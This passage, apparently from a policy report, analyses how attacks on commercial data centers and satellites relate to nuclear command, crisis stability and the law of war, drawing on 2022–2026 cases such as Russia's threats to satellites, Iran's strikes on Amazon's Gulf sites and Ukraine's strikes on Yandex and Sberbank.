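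Russia did not join that statement, and it inherited Perimetr, a system that comes closer to automatic launch than anything the United States is known to have. The Soviet Union built it because its leaders feared an attack might kill them before they could order retaliation, and they didn't trust their generals enough to delegate the decision. Once someone had activated it, Perimetr would enable a launch without further action by the leadership if certain conditions were met. According to the usual accounts, those conditions included signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the high command, and a small crew in a bunker still had a part in the launch. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimetr was still in service.

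A conventional strike on a Russian data center shouldn't trigger Perimetr, because it wouldn't produce the signs of a nuclear explosion. A larger attack that cut communications with Moscow would be more dangerous, since Russian leaders might activate the system as a precaution. Perimetr was built decades before modern AI, but Long worries that a future leader in a similar position might want an AI imitation of himself to decide on retaliation after his death.

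### If a commercial data center went dark

American engineers built nuclear command to keep working during a nuclear war, which would do far more damage than the loss of one commercial building, or even ten. If an attack destroyed the command centers on the ground, officers could run the war from aircraft. The Navy's E-6B can relay orders to submarines by trailing a long antenna, and its crew can launch land-based missiles if the launch centers are gone. About ten radio stations around the world also broadcast to submerged submarines. Each order goes out by several routes at once, so an enemy would have to block all of them to stop it.

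Much of the older equipment is also analog or isolated from public networks, which makes it hard to reach from a hacked cloud account. The Pentagon is replacing it with digital equipment, which will create more connections to attack. The Congressional Budget Office expects the military to spend $154 billion maintaining and modernizing nuclear command from 2025 to 2034.

The hardened system also serves conventional forces. Most NC3 systems support both nuclear and conventional missions, according to a government audit quoted by Saltini and colleagues. The AEHF satellites, which carry launch orders through jamming, have mostly carried conventional messages in practice, as Hays notes. American nuclear command is therefore heavily entangled with the rest of the military, as Acton argues, but much less with commercial AI.

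Hybrid designs could change this. Gebara recalled that when he was a lieutenant, nuclear command was completely separate from conventional systems. He now wants it to benefit from the military's work to link sensors and weapons across all the services, so that a message that fails by one route can take another. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force planned to spend about $68 million on research into commercial technology for nuclear command. That is a tiny part of the overall budget, but it shows the direction some planners favor.

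A commercial link used only as a backup would make nuclear command safer. If an enemy destroyed it, officers could still send orders by other routes. But if a commercial link replaced a military one, an attack on the company would also be an attack on the president's ability to reach the forces. Leaders would then fear that they might soon be unable to retaliate, and that fear drives crisis instability.

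In the difficult intermediate case, officers might keep the old certified system as a backup but do their daily work with a commercial AI tool because it was faster and gave them a better picture. After a few years, few of them would have much practice with the backup. If a strike on a data center then disabled the tool, nuclear command would still meet its formal requirements, but its officers would be using an unfamiliar system during a half hour of extreme pressure. Regular exercises without the commercial tools would reduce this danger, though a rival might not know whether the United States held them.

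## What followed when Russia threatened commercial satellites?

In 2022 Ukraine's army was relying on satellites that private companies had launched mostly for other customers, which gave Russia a problem much like the one a shared data center would pose. That October a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that such satellites might be legitimate targets. Since then Russia has jammed them and flown a military satellite close to one, but as of late November 2026 there is no public report that it has physically attacked any. Only some of Russia's likely reasons for holding back would also protect data centers.

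### The threat and the reply

Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy director in the Russian foreign ministry's arms control department, made the best-known version of the threat on October 26, 2022. He told the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which debates disarmament, that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliatory strike." Russian state news agency TASS reported this as a warning about American commercial satellites.

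Vorontsov had used similar wording on September 12, when he said that the use of civilian satellites in Ukraine amounted to "indirect involvement in military conflicts", according to *Russia says private satellites could become 'legitimate target' during wartime*. On October 4, Vorontsov (2022) read the First Committee a similar warning from his superior, Vladimir Yermakov, who has since repeated it at the UN.

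Vorontsov's threat was vague. He said "may", named no company and did not say what Russia would do. The American reply was no more precise. SpaceWar's *US to 'hold Russia accountable' if satellites attacked* (2022) reports that John Kirby, a White House spokesman, promised "an appropriate response in an appropriate way". *White House says US would respond if Russia targets commercial satellites* reports that the White House press secretary said the response would come "in a time and manner of our choosing". "Legitimate target" is a legal claim that lawyers could dispute, but neither government spent much time on the law.

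### Hacking and jamming

Russia had already attacked a commercial satellite network eight months before Vorontsov spoke. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before the invasion began, hackers broke into the network of KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces were among the network's customers. The hackers reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect, but they did not harm the satellite itself.

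The attack disconnected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. About 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in Germany, kept generating power, but their operator could no longer monitor them remotely. Viasat shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems. In May 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Russia, but none of them responded with force.

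If the hackers wanted only to cut off the Ukrainian army, they disabled many more modems than they needed to. They may not have known how to separate the military customers from the rest, or may not have cared. Someone who attacked a cloud company to stop one customer's work could likewise disrupt other customers, some of whom might be in countries with no part in the dispute.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, soon became more important to Ukraine than Viasat. Ukrainian troops use it to communicate and to guide drones. Russia has tried to jam it, with limited success. Broadband Breakfast's *Inside Russia's and China's Potential Plots to Take Down Starlink* (2026) describes a Russian jammer called Volna Kupol Garant that disrupts connections within about 2.5 kilometers and can jam only one satellite at a time. It can seriously affect a unit in one village, but it doesn't threaten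 the network as a whole.

Russian troops apparently used Starlink too, without permission. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government began requiring Ukrainian users to register their terminals and disabled unregistered ones. SpaceX also cut off terminals moving faster than 75 kilometers an hour, which stopped Russian drones from using them. Until then, Russia had its own reason not to interfere with the satellites.

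### The approach to ICEYE-X36

In October 2026 Russia came closer to a physical attack than it had before. The Finnish company ICEYE operates radar imaging satellites and supplies some of the images to Ukraine. One of the satellites, ICEYE-X36, belongs to an American subsidiary and is registered in the United States. On October 18 a Russian military satellite, Kosmos-2612, drew up beside it after four days of maneuvers, according to Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026).

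Nobody outside Russia seems sure how close Kosmos-2612 came to the American satellite. The astronomer Marco Langbroek estimated the distance on his blog at between 26 and 470 meters. LB.ua's *Axios* (2026) reports an estimate of about 540 meters from the tracking company LeoLabs. Aaj Tak's *रूसी मिलिट्री सैटेलाइट अमेरिकी सैटेलाइट के एकदम करीब से गुजरा* reports an estimate of about 60 meters from another company, COMSPOC, which also found that Kosmos-2612 stayed within two kilometers for about a day. The satellites were moving at walking pace or slower relative to each other.

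American diplomats took the maneuver as a threat. Brian Hardesty, an adviser to the US delegation, told the First Committee that it seemed "consistent with an on-orbit weapons operation" (Eckel, *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby*). Russia's delegate called the American claims absurd without discussing the maneuver. He pointed instead to a recent statement by the US Air Force secretary that the United States has weapons in orbit.

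Kosmos-2612 then moved away. ICEYE-X36 was still serving customers in late November, according to Newsbomb's *Ο πόλεμος στο διάστημα ξεκίνησε*, which summarizes Der Spiegel's interview with ICEYE co-founder Rafał Modrzewski. Modrzewski would not guess at Russia's motive and admitted that ICEYE had learned about the approach from others.

The episode shows how little an observer can infer about intent from a satellite's movements. Kosmos-2612 could have been photographing ICEYE-X36, rehearsing an attack, or reminding ICEYE that Russia could reach its satellites. The United States assumed something close to the worst, yet it responded with a speech. It is mildly reassuring that ambiguous behavior did not provoke a stronger response, but American officials had days to think and had lost nothing.

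### Weapons for whole constellations

Russia showed in 2021 that it can destroy a satellite in low orbit when it shot down one of its own. Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites, so shooting them down one by one would be impractical. Western governments suspect that Russia is developing a weapon that could disable many at once.

In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but said Russia had not deployed it, according to WHYY's *Russia is working on a weapon to destroy satellites* (2024). Press reports described a nuclear device that could damage thousands of satellites with one explosion. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that the intelligence services of two NATO countries suspect Russia is developing a weapon that would release hundreds of thousands of dense pellets, a few millimeters across, into Starlink's orbits.

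Many specialists doubt reports of the pellet weapon. Jacobs, in *Intelligence agencies warn Russia may be developing a new way*, quotes Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, who leads an annual survey of anti-satellite weapons, as saying "I don't buy it." She thinks any such work may not have left the laboratory. The commander of Canada's military space division had seen no evidence of the weapon but called it "not implausible", according to SlashGear's *Reports Of A Russian Weapon Aimed At Starlink*.

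Russian officials have kept up the threats. On October 4, 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, responded to a Ukrainian request for American sanctions on Rassvet, a Russian satellite network meant to rival Starlink. He said blocking Rassvet would bring "full-scale space warfare" and that Starlink's satellites would fall like ornaments from a dried-up Christmas tree, according to Yeni Safak's *Medvedev warns blocking Rassvet could trigger 'full-scale space warfare'*. Medvedev often makes lurid threats, so this is weak evidence that Russia plans to attack the satellites.

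### Starshield

The United States has partly separated its military's use of Starlink from everyone else's. Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, has its own contracts, terminals and encryption. SpaceX has also built satellites for American intelligence under the Starshield name. But when the US Space Force first bought Starshield communications in 2023, a spokeswoman said the service would run over the Starlink constellation. Much of the separation is therefore in who can use the service and how well it protects their messages. Similarly, the Pentagon's level 5 cloud rules require separate servers but allow them to share a building with other customers' servers.

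That helps against spies and hackers, but it doesn't help an attacker who wants to spare civilians, since the same satellite may be carrying an artillery unit's messages and a family's video call. The attacker also couldn't check a claim that a particular satellite carried no military traffic.

Starshield users also depend on SpaceX. Ukraine gets the service through a contract with the US government that expires in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). In October 2026 the service in Ukraine slowed down, and a speed limit of 160 kilometers an hour made it harder to chase fast Russian drones. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that Musk had personally ordered the restrictions, according to UNN's *Ukraine's contract for access to Starshield is nearing its end* (2026). The restrictions were still unresolved in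 late November, according to Vivdych's *US wants Ukraine's strikes closer to the front* (2026). If the Journal's sources are right, a company that runs the infrastructure can limit a military service even when it sells that service separately.

### Why Russia has held back

Starlink's size is the most obvious reason Russia hasn't destroyed its satellites, but it can't be the only one, because Russia hasn't destroyed KA-SAT, a single satellite, or any of ICEYE's dozens either. The satellites that Russian spacecraft have followed this year belong to ICEYE and to the communications companies Intelsat and Eutelsat, whose fleets are much smaller than Starlink. Russia may see these companies as easier to intimidate.

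The risk of debris explains more of Russia's restraint. The 2021 test left over 1,500 trackable fragments, according to IO+'s *Russia seizes global power with Starlink and nuclear space weapon* (2026). Starlink orbits at about 550 kilometers, above both the International Space Station, where Russian cosmonauts live, and China's Tiangong station. Fragments from an attack on Starlink would drift down through both stations' orbits for years. Adevărul's *Rusia amenință cu un „război spațial la scară largă* reports that analysts think this risk could stop Moscow from using the pellet weapon at all. Russia also has more satellites of its own to lose now, with over 30 Rassvet satellites launched in 2026 and hundreds more planned. Debris would not deter every kind of attack, though, because a satellite as close to its target as Kosmos-2612 was might be able to disable it without shattering it.

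Russia also has to consider the American response. In The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft*, the rocketry commentator Georgy Trishkin said a direct attack on ICEYE-X36 was unlikely because it would count as aggression against the United States. He was wrong to call the satellite Pentagon property, but its American registration probably has much the same effect. Viasat is American too, and hacking it brought Russia little more than condemnation. Moscow may have concluded that it could get away with hacking and jamming but not with destroying a satellite.

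Hacking and jamming are also cheaper, and they may be good enough for a commander who needs to cut off an enemy unit for an afternoon.

Outsiders can't tell from Russia's inaction which of these reasons explains it. Russia may simply be saving its anti-satellite weapons for a larger war. It regards destroying American satellites as part of its plan for nuclear war, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026). If so, shooting down satellites to help its army in Donetsk could look like the start of that plan, which is a good reason not to do it. But four years of restraint in Ukraine would then be a poor guide to a war between Russia and the United States, when Moscow might also want to blind warning satellites.

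### How far the comparison carries

| Feature | Starlink | A satellite like ICEYE-X36 | A frontier training campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Over 10,000 | Dozens in the fleet | A handful per company |
| Replacing a loss | Routine | Months or longer | Months to years |
| Location | Orbit, outside any country's territory | Orbit, outside any country's territory | Usually the developer's home country |
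| People present | None | None | Technicians, guards, often builders |
| Reversible attack | Jamming | Jamming | Some cyberattacks |
| Danger to the attacker's own property | Debris | Debris | Little |

Starlink is protected by its large number of satellites, but a training campus is a single large target, more like KA-SAT. Companies spread inference over many regions, which gives it some of the same protection. Inference, which armed forces use every day, is therefore easier to protect this way than the training campuses a preventive attacker would want to destroy.

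An attacker would not have to worry about debris either. Missiles that wrecked a campus in Tennessee would do no direct harm to data centers in Gansu, so one of the best explanations for Russia's restraint in orbit would not apply to attacks on the ground.

A missile strike on an American data center campus would probably kill people and damage American territory, while destroying a satellite does neither. The threat of retaliation for a strike on a campus should therefore be more believable. Such threats don't always prevent attacks, as Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers showed, though those data centers were on the soil of America's partners and the war had already begun.

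Russia's preference for mild methods is the most encouraging part of the record, and it fits the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that states can sabotage AI projects without bombing them. But Russia mostly wanted to weaken an army during a battle, and a few hours of jamming can do that. A government trying to stop a rival from finishing a model would need sabotage that takes months to repair, because a campus that comes back online the next day has lost almost nothing. If it failed, it would have to either accept the model or destroy the machines. Russia has not had to make that choice about Starlink.

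## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026?

In 2026, Russia, Iran and Ukraine bombed commercial data centers, though Russia has so far left commercial satellites intact. All three were already at war, and they justified the strikes by saying that the sites were used for military work or that the enemy had hit similar sites first. None of them claimed to be stopping a rival's frontier AI. Russia, the only nuclear-armed country to lose data centers on its own soil, has responded with further conventional strikes.

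### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Before sunrise on March 1, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third one, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two researchers at the British defense think tank RUSI.

Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran deliberately hit the Bahrain site to "identify the role" of such centers in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Taken literally, this means that Iran didn't know the site's role and attacked it to find out. RUSI also thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. It suggests that Iran wanted to scare off investors, hurt American technology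 companies and disrupt daily life, with any military damage a bonus.

Iranian state media cited reports that the US military was using Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). But Pentagon rules require sensitive data to be kept in the United States by default, and Amazon has declined to say what the Gulf sites held. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thought the target was very likely purely civilian, according to *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (Desmarais, 2026). By December, no public evidence had emerged of US military work at any of the three sites.

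The strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three availability zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Three Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported outages. Abuwasel writes that many affected companies had little or no business in the Middle East and had not known that their computing passed through it. Military customers of a cloud company could also be unaware of which regions their computing passes through.

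A damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline in mid-September, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). That month Amazon told customers it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged facilities, though most customers had recovered using copies elsewhere, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

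### Iran's later threats

Soon after the attack another Iranian news agency, Tasnim, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Johnson's *Iran Has Found the AI Bubble's Pressure Point*, a blog post openly scornful of Washington, reports that a Revolutionary Guards channel named 17 American companies a few weeks later, including JPMorgan Chase and Tesla. If Johnson is right about the second list, military computing was hardly the criterion for inclusion.

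Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a planned five-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. In November, Iran's Mehr News Agency argued that a data center loses its immunity as a civilian site if it serves both the economy and military aims, though lawyers would heavily qualify that claim. The agency also noted that the campus is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American forces.

The threats have had some effect. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising the plan (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country now wants a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one campus of ten square miles. The Journal reported that OpenAI, which Emirati and American officials had announced as the first tenant, had not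 signed a lease. Splitting up the campus would limit what one attack could destroy, but it would suit inference better than training.

In October, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, again threatened to attack the Gulf's data centers if the fighting resumed. He later told CNN that such attacks would bring a "massive" crash in the American stock market, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*. CNN consulted about half a dozen analysts, who expected serious damage to Gulf economies if the attacks were large and sustained, but no American crash. Amazon's shares rose about 3 percent after the March strikes, partly, Abuwasel suggests, because customers would now pay for copies in more than one region.

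### Russia's strikes on Ukraine

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centers in September. From September 23 to early October it damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

Russia's defense ministry usually names a military purpose for each target. CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site, lists several examples. The ministry said that one company processed intelligence for Ukraine's army, another carried the Ukrainian defense ministry's internet traffic, and a third handled foreign communications for the intelligence services. It also said that a bank's data center in Kyiv stored intelligence.

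Nobody outside the ministry appears to have confirmed these claims, though some may be true, since Ukraine's army does use commercial computing. Its battlefield management system, Delta, runs on a public cloud, according to RUSI. But Moscow also called the strikes a "mandatory digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). That phrase suggests that cutting off ordinary Ukrainians was at least part of the aim.

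The effects depended largely on how well each company had prepared. After a strike on September 25, the telecom company Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day, a strike forced another company, Cosmonova, to shut its data center, and several television channels went off the air. One attack briefly cut off the internet for 100,000 households. Ukraine has started moving digital infrastructure underground.

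The strikes continued into December. On November 22 the ministry reported hitting MKM Telecom's server rooms to disrupt the Ukrainian army's logistics and communications, according to Kommersant. On December 2 drones hit a data center in Dnipro that, the ministry said, helped the army process intelligence and satellite images. A day later the ministry claimed to have destroyed another data center in Vyshhorod, near Kyiv, according to the Russian regional news site V102.

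### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

In October, Ukraine hit data centers belonging to Yandex and Sberbank, Russia's two leading AI developers. Yandex, often called Russia's Google, trains its YandexGPT models on three supercomputers. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, makes a rival model called GigaChat.

| Site | Date | What it held | Reported effect | What stands beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
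| Yandex, Sasovo | October 8 | Two supercomputers | Fire, complete shutdown | Machine-tool plant that supplies the defense industry |
| Yandex, Kaluga | October 9 | Yandex's largest data center, designed for 63 megawatts | Several modules disabled | Industrial park |
| Yandex, Vladimir | October 11 | One supercomputer | Complete shutdown | Nothing reported |
| Sberbank, Balakovo | Reported October 14 | Planned site of Russia's largest supercomputer, due in 2027 | Services normal, according to the bank | Nuclear and hydroelectric power plants |

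President Volodymyr Zelensky did not explicitly claim the strikes. Asked about them on October 8, he said that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion" and that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of the machine-tool plant, which has been under British sanctions since 2024. It was unclear at first whether Ukraine was aiming at the plant, the servers or both, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*.

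Russians had trouble with email, payments and train bookings, and several state news sites went down. Yandex eventually recovered about 97 percent of the affected cloud customer data, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. As in the Gulf, the customers who lost data permanently were those without backups.

Yandex said on October 26 that all three of its supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, where they would go back to training language models, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) had said that smoke and soot probably ruined much of the equipment. They expected cleaning to take months and replacing Nvidia chips to take years.

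Yandex said it was still setting the machines up on October 26, so the strikes stopped them for at least two weeks. The company has reasons to play down its losses.

### Was Ukraine trying to stop Russian AI?

Ukraine hit both Yandex sites that housed supercomputers and the site where Sberbank plans to put a larger one. Reuters presented the Sberbank strike as an attack on Russia's AI ambitions (CNA, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions*, 2026). If that is right, these strikes are the closest yet to a preventive attack on a rival's AI.

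The choice of targets is not strong evidence that Ukraine was aiming for supercomputers. Yandex has five or six data centers, depending on the report. If Ukraine had picked three of them at random, it would have had a 20 to 30 percent chance of hitting both sites with supercomputers. The other two sites hit were Yandex's largest data center and Russia's largest, obvious targets for anyone trying to disrupt online services. Zelensky's explanation, that the strikes were retaliation in kind, fits the facts just as well.

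Russia also had no frontier AI project for Ukraine to stop. Yandex's best supercomputer uses Nvidia's A100, an old chip, and would rank about 101st in the world today. Sberbank, which sells a Russian model, says that Russian developers are six to nine months behind the Americans and Chinese. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of three to five years, which sanctions on chips make more plausible. Either way, Ukraine had no reason to fear that Russia was about to build a decisive AI system.

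### How Moscow reacted

The Kremlin's first public response was mild. On October 13 its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the government was discussing the difficulties at Yandex, which he called a strong company, according to CNA's *Kremlin says the government is discussing Yandex's problems after Ukrainian strikes*. Two days later Putin said Russia was retaliating. "They took the first step and we began to answer," he said, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026). Both presidents describe their own strikes as a reply to the other's. But Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers for about two weeks before the first Yandex strike, so it's hard to say how many of its later strikes were retaliation.

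Ukraine's military also claimed to have hit sites connected with Russia's nuclear missiles on October 9, the day of the Kaluga strike. The sites were a research institute for launch complexes and a center for eliminating intercontinental ballistic missiles, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). If the center dismantles old missiles, as its name suggests, losing it would not weaken Russia's deterrent. A nervous government could still have seen a pattern in simultaneous attacks on its computing and missile facilities, but Moscow showed no public sign of doing so.

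Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also allows nuclear use in response to a massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border, and Ukraine's drone raids nearly fit that description. On November 23 Dmitry Medvedev wrote in an article that Ukraine and NATO had already crossed the threshold for a preventive nuclear strike, but that Moscow saw no immediate need for one. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, considers such statements an attempt to frighten Ukraine's allies, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal. The institute notes that years of Ukrainian strikes inside Russia have not made nuclear use more likely. Press reports of Medvedev's article don't mention data centers.

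In the same article, Medvedev argued that a large conventional attack could justify nuclear use if it threatened to cause a man-made or environmental catastrophe, according to Fakti.bg's *Dmitry Medvedev Allows for a Preventive Nuclear Strike*. Sberbank's data center is next to a nuclear power plant. A stray drone there could have caused a disaster that Medvedev would count as grounds for escalation, even though neither the bank nor the plant has a known connection to Russia's weapons.

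### What can be inferred

Russia lost the use of its leading AI company's supercomputers in an attack on its own territory, and it responded conventionally. A strike on a nuclear power's AI computing therefore doesn't have to set off a nuclear crisis. How far this applies to the United States or China is uncertain, because both have invested far more in AI.

The Yandex strikes don't test the entanglement argument. There is no public evidence that Yandex's machines supported Russia's missile warning or nuclear command. The attacker also had no nuclear weapons, as with the strikes on Russia's radars and bombers. Moscow's restraint is therefore almost no evidence of how a state would respond if a nuclear power struck a data center that supported that state's nuclear forces.

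The Gulf attacks are even less of a test. The victims were an American company and two countries without nuclear weapons. The United States was already bombing Iran, so outsiders can't separate its response to the data center attacks from the rest of the war.

Iran probably didn't know whether the data centers it hit did any military work, but attacked them anyway. Russia has claimed a military use for almost every site without offering proof that outsiders could check. A government that keeps sensitive work out of a commercial data center therefore can't count on an enemy to know that or to spare the building because of it.

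An attacker may not know afterwards what it has achieved. Ukraine could see the fire at Sasovo, but for more than two weeks the public had no reliable information about what had happened to the supercomputers. A government trying to stop a training run would face the same problem. It might strike a second or third time to be sure, and each strike would make it harder for the victim to believe that the aim was limited.

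Companies are also moving abroad in response, which could draw other countries into the war. Some Russian businesses have looked at data centers in Kazakhstan, and a few have reportedly begun to move there. Others are talking to the government about building in countries that Moscow considers friendly. If Russian military work followed them, Ukraine could strike it only by attacking a country it is not at war with.

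## When does the law of war permit an attack on a shared data center?

Iran and Russia both defended their strikes by saying that the data centers did military work. If true, that would matter a great deal under the law of war, because whether a building is a lawful target depends mainly on what it does for the enemy's armed forces. A data center that runs an army's targeting software fairly clearly qualifies. Lawyers will probably disagree about one that is training the army's next AI model, and they already disagree about how much civilian computing an attacker may destroy along with the military part.

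### Whether force is lawful at all

The rules on targets apply once fighting has begun. The United Nations Charter governs whether a state may start the fighting. It bans the use of force between states, except when the Security Council authorizes it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Many governments and lawyers also accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen.

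A government that bombed a rival's training campus in peacetime to slow its AI would struggle to justify the attack under any exception to the ban on using force. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the possibility that the model will give the rival an advantage next year does not make an attack imminent. Grimal and Pollard (2023) argue that some force against non-imminent threats could become lawful if states used AI to help plan their self-defense, but they call their stance "highly provocative". The closest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from building a nuclear weapon. The Security Council unanimously condemned it.

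The AI Frontiers essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that sabotaging a rival's superintelligence project would be self-defense, because the rival's bid for total dominance is the aggression. It responds to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, who had called threats of such sabotage "unilateral and coercive". A frightened government might well make the self-defense argument, but it is far from current law. Hendrycks and colleagues call the attacks they expect "preventive sabotage", and prevention is the hardest justification for force to defend legally.

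If the government attacked anyway, the law of war would apply from the first strike. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, as Just Security explains, so a strike can be an illegal act of war even if the campus was a lawful target.

### The two-part test

Lawyers call a lawful target a "military objective". The standard definition is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An object has to meet two conditions:

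1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Anything that fails either condition is a civilian object, and nobody may target it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but customary law binds them, and Just Security describes the definition as universally accepted.

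For a data center, the important words are "use", meaning what the military does with it now, and "purpose", meaning what the military will do with it later. It is fairly easy to show that a data center contributes to military action, but harder to show that attacking it would bring a military advantage, because the advantage has to be concrete. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual says that the advantage need not be immediate but cannot be "merely hypothetical or speculative".

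An attacker often won't know what a data center does. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), by two law professors at West Point, points out that this presumption is narrow. It covers houses and schools but not communication facilities, and a commercial data center could arguably belong in either group. It also covers only present use, so it gives a site less protection when an attacker claims the site will be used for military work later.

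Until July 2023, the United States rejected any presumption of protection from attack. The Pentagon's manual now tells commanders to presume that objects are protected unless the information they have indicates otherwise. Some West Point professors consider it unsettled whether the presumption binds states that haven't joined Additional Protocol I.

An attack's legality depends on the information the attacker had when it decided to strike. If a government bombs a data center campus only to slow a rival's development of an AI model, and later learns that the rival's army rented part of the campus, it can't use that discovery as its legal defense.

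### Four data centers

Suppose that two countries are at war and one of them has four data centers.

The first runs models that pick targets for its army, which makes it a military objective on almost any reading. UNIDIR argues that a backup copy elsewhere doesn't change that, because the attacker's advantage has to be assessed without regard to backups. Just Security agrees that the site would remain a target, but adds that the attacker would gain less by hitting it, which makes civilian harm harder to justify.

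A data center that trained a military targeting model last year and now does only civilian work is not a lawful target. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on the facts at the time of the attack, not on past use. Destroying the site wouldn't take the model away from the army, which has its own copy.

A data center is not a lawful target just because its owner has a defense contract, if the company does that work elsewhere. The building itself has to serve the military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes a similar point about Iran's threats against American companies in the Gulf, saying that American ownership or ties do not make these companies military objectives. A contract that committed the building to future military work would be different, because it could give the building a military "purpose", according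 to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026).

The last data center is training the next version of the army's model, and the army has said publicly that it depends on the improvements. Cameron Stanley made a similar statement about Grok to an American court. Lawyers could disagree about at least three things in this case.

- **How close the connection to the fighting must be.** The Pentagon's manual says that a contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate". A study group of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". The United States also counts industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, which many other governments reject.
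- **Whether the campus resembles a weapons factory.** An attacker can bomb a tank factory before any tank leaves it. A model built for targeting looks similar, but a general-purpose model that will mostly serve civilians is more like steel, some of which ends up in tanks.
- **When the army would get the model.** Kalpouzos thinks that a site could be targetable if it is currently training a model used in military operations, and his examples include fine-tuning the way it classifies objects. That kind of work might reach soldiers within weeks. A large training run can take months, with testing still to come, and the war might be over by then.

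The army's statement would help an attacker show that the campus contributes to military action. It would be weaker evidence that an attack would bring a military advantage, because Stanley described a military that would gradually fall behind rather than lose a working system. The case for attacking such a campus therefore seems weak in a war that both sides expect to last weeks, and fairly strong in one that has already lasted two years. The case is also strongest under the American reading of the law, which would make it easier to justify attacks on the many such campuses in the United States.

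### When civilians share the building

Even when a data center is a lawful target, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is, choosing a method that reduces civilian harm and warning civilians when circumstances allow.

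Just Security describes two competing positions on how these rules apply to a building with both military and civilian users. The United States and Israel hold that if the military part can't be attacked separately, the whole building is a military objective, and damage to the civilian part doesn't count as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker still has to weigh the damage to the civilian part and try to avoid it.

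Suppose an army rents one floor of a ten-floor data center, and a missile would burn down the whole building. Under the American and Israeli view, the attacker can ignore the nine floors of civilian servers, but it has to count the technicians inside, people nearby and any foreseeable deaths elsewhere, such as at a hospital that lost a critical service. Under the ICRC's view, it has to count the nine floors too. It also has to consider a narrower method, such as hacking the army's systems, if one would work.

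Neither view counts mere inconvenience to civilians, such as a chatbot's users losing access. People who can't reach their bank accounts for a week count only if they suffer physical harm, such as severe hunger. The views differ mainly over whether to count the value of the machines. On a frontier training campus these may be worth billions of dollars, so under the American view a small military tenant could expose a very large civilian investment to attack.

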